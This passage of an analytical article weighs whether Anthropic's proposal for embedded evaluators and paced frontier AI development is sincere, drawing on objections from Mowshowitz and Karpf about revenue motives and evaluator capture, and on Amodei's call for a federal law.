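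It was also unclear who the leader was. Anthropic had the larger revenue in September, but OpenAI's Astra had taken the top score on Epoch's index earlier that month. A cynic could say that a company that had just lost first place wanted everyone to slow down so it could catch up. The cynical explanation is hard to test because it works whether Anthropic was ahead or behind. Altman and Musk's support is slightly better evidence, because they would have little reason to welcome a plan that plainly locked in a rival's advantage.

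Anthropic replies that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

Karpf's most practical objection is to the evaluators. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires them to, and he doubts that the arrangement would work if it were voluntary. He expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron. METR's assessment was unpaid, but that doesn't remove the salary gap, and Anthropic's job offer to one of METR's team shows that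 the worry is realistic.

Amodei answered part of this objection in his November essay, where he asked for a federal law with five elements, including embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and broader pacing of frontier development. He wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he wanted companies that obeyed the law to still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for that liability. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Anthropic decides how long its evaluators stay and what they may publish.
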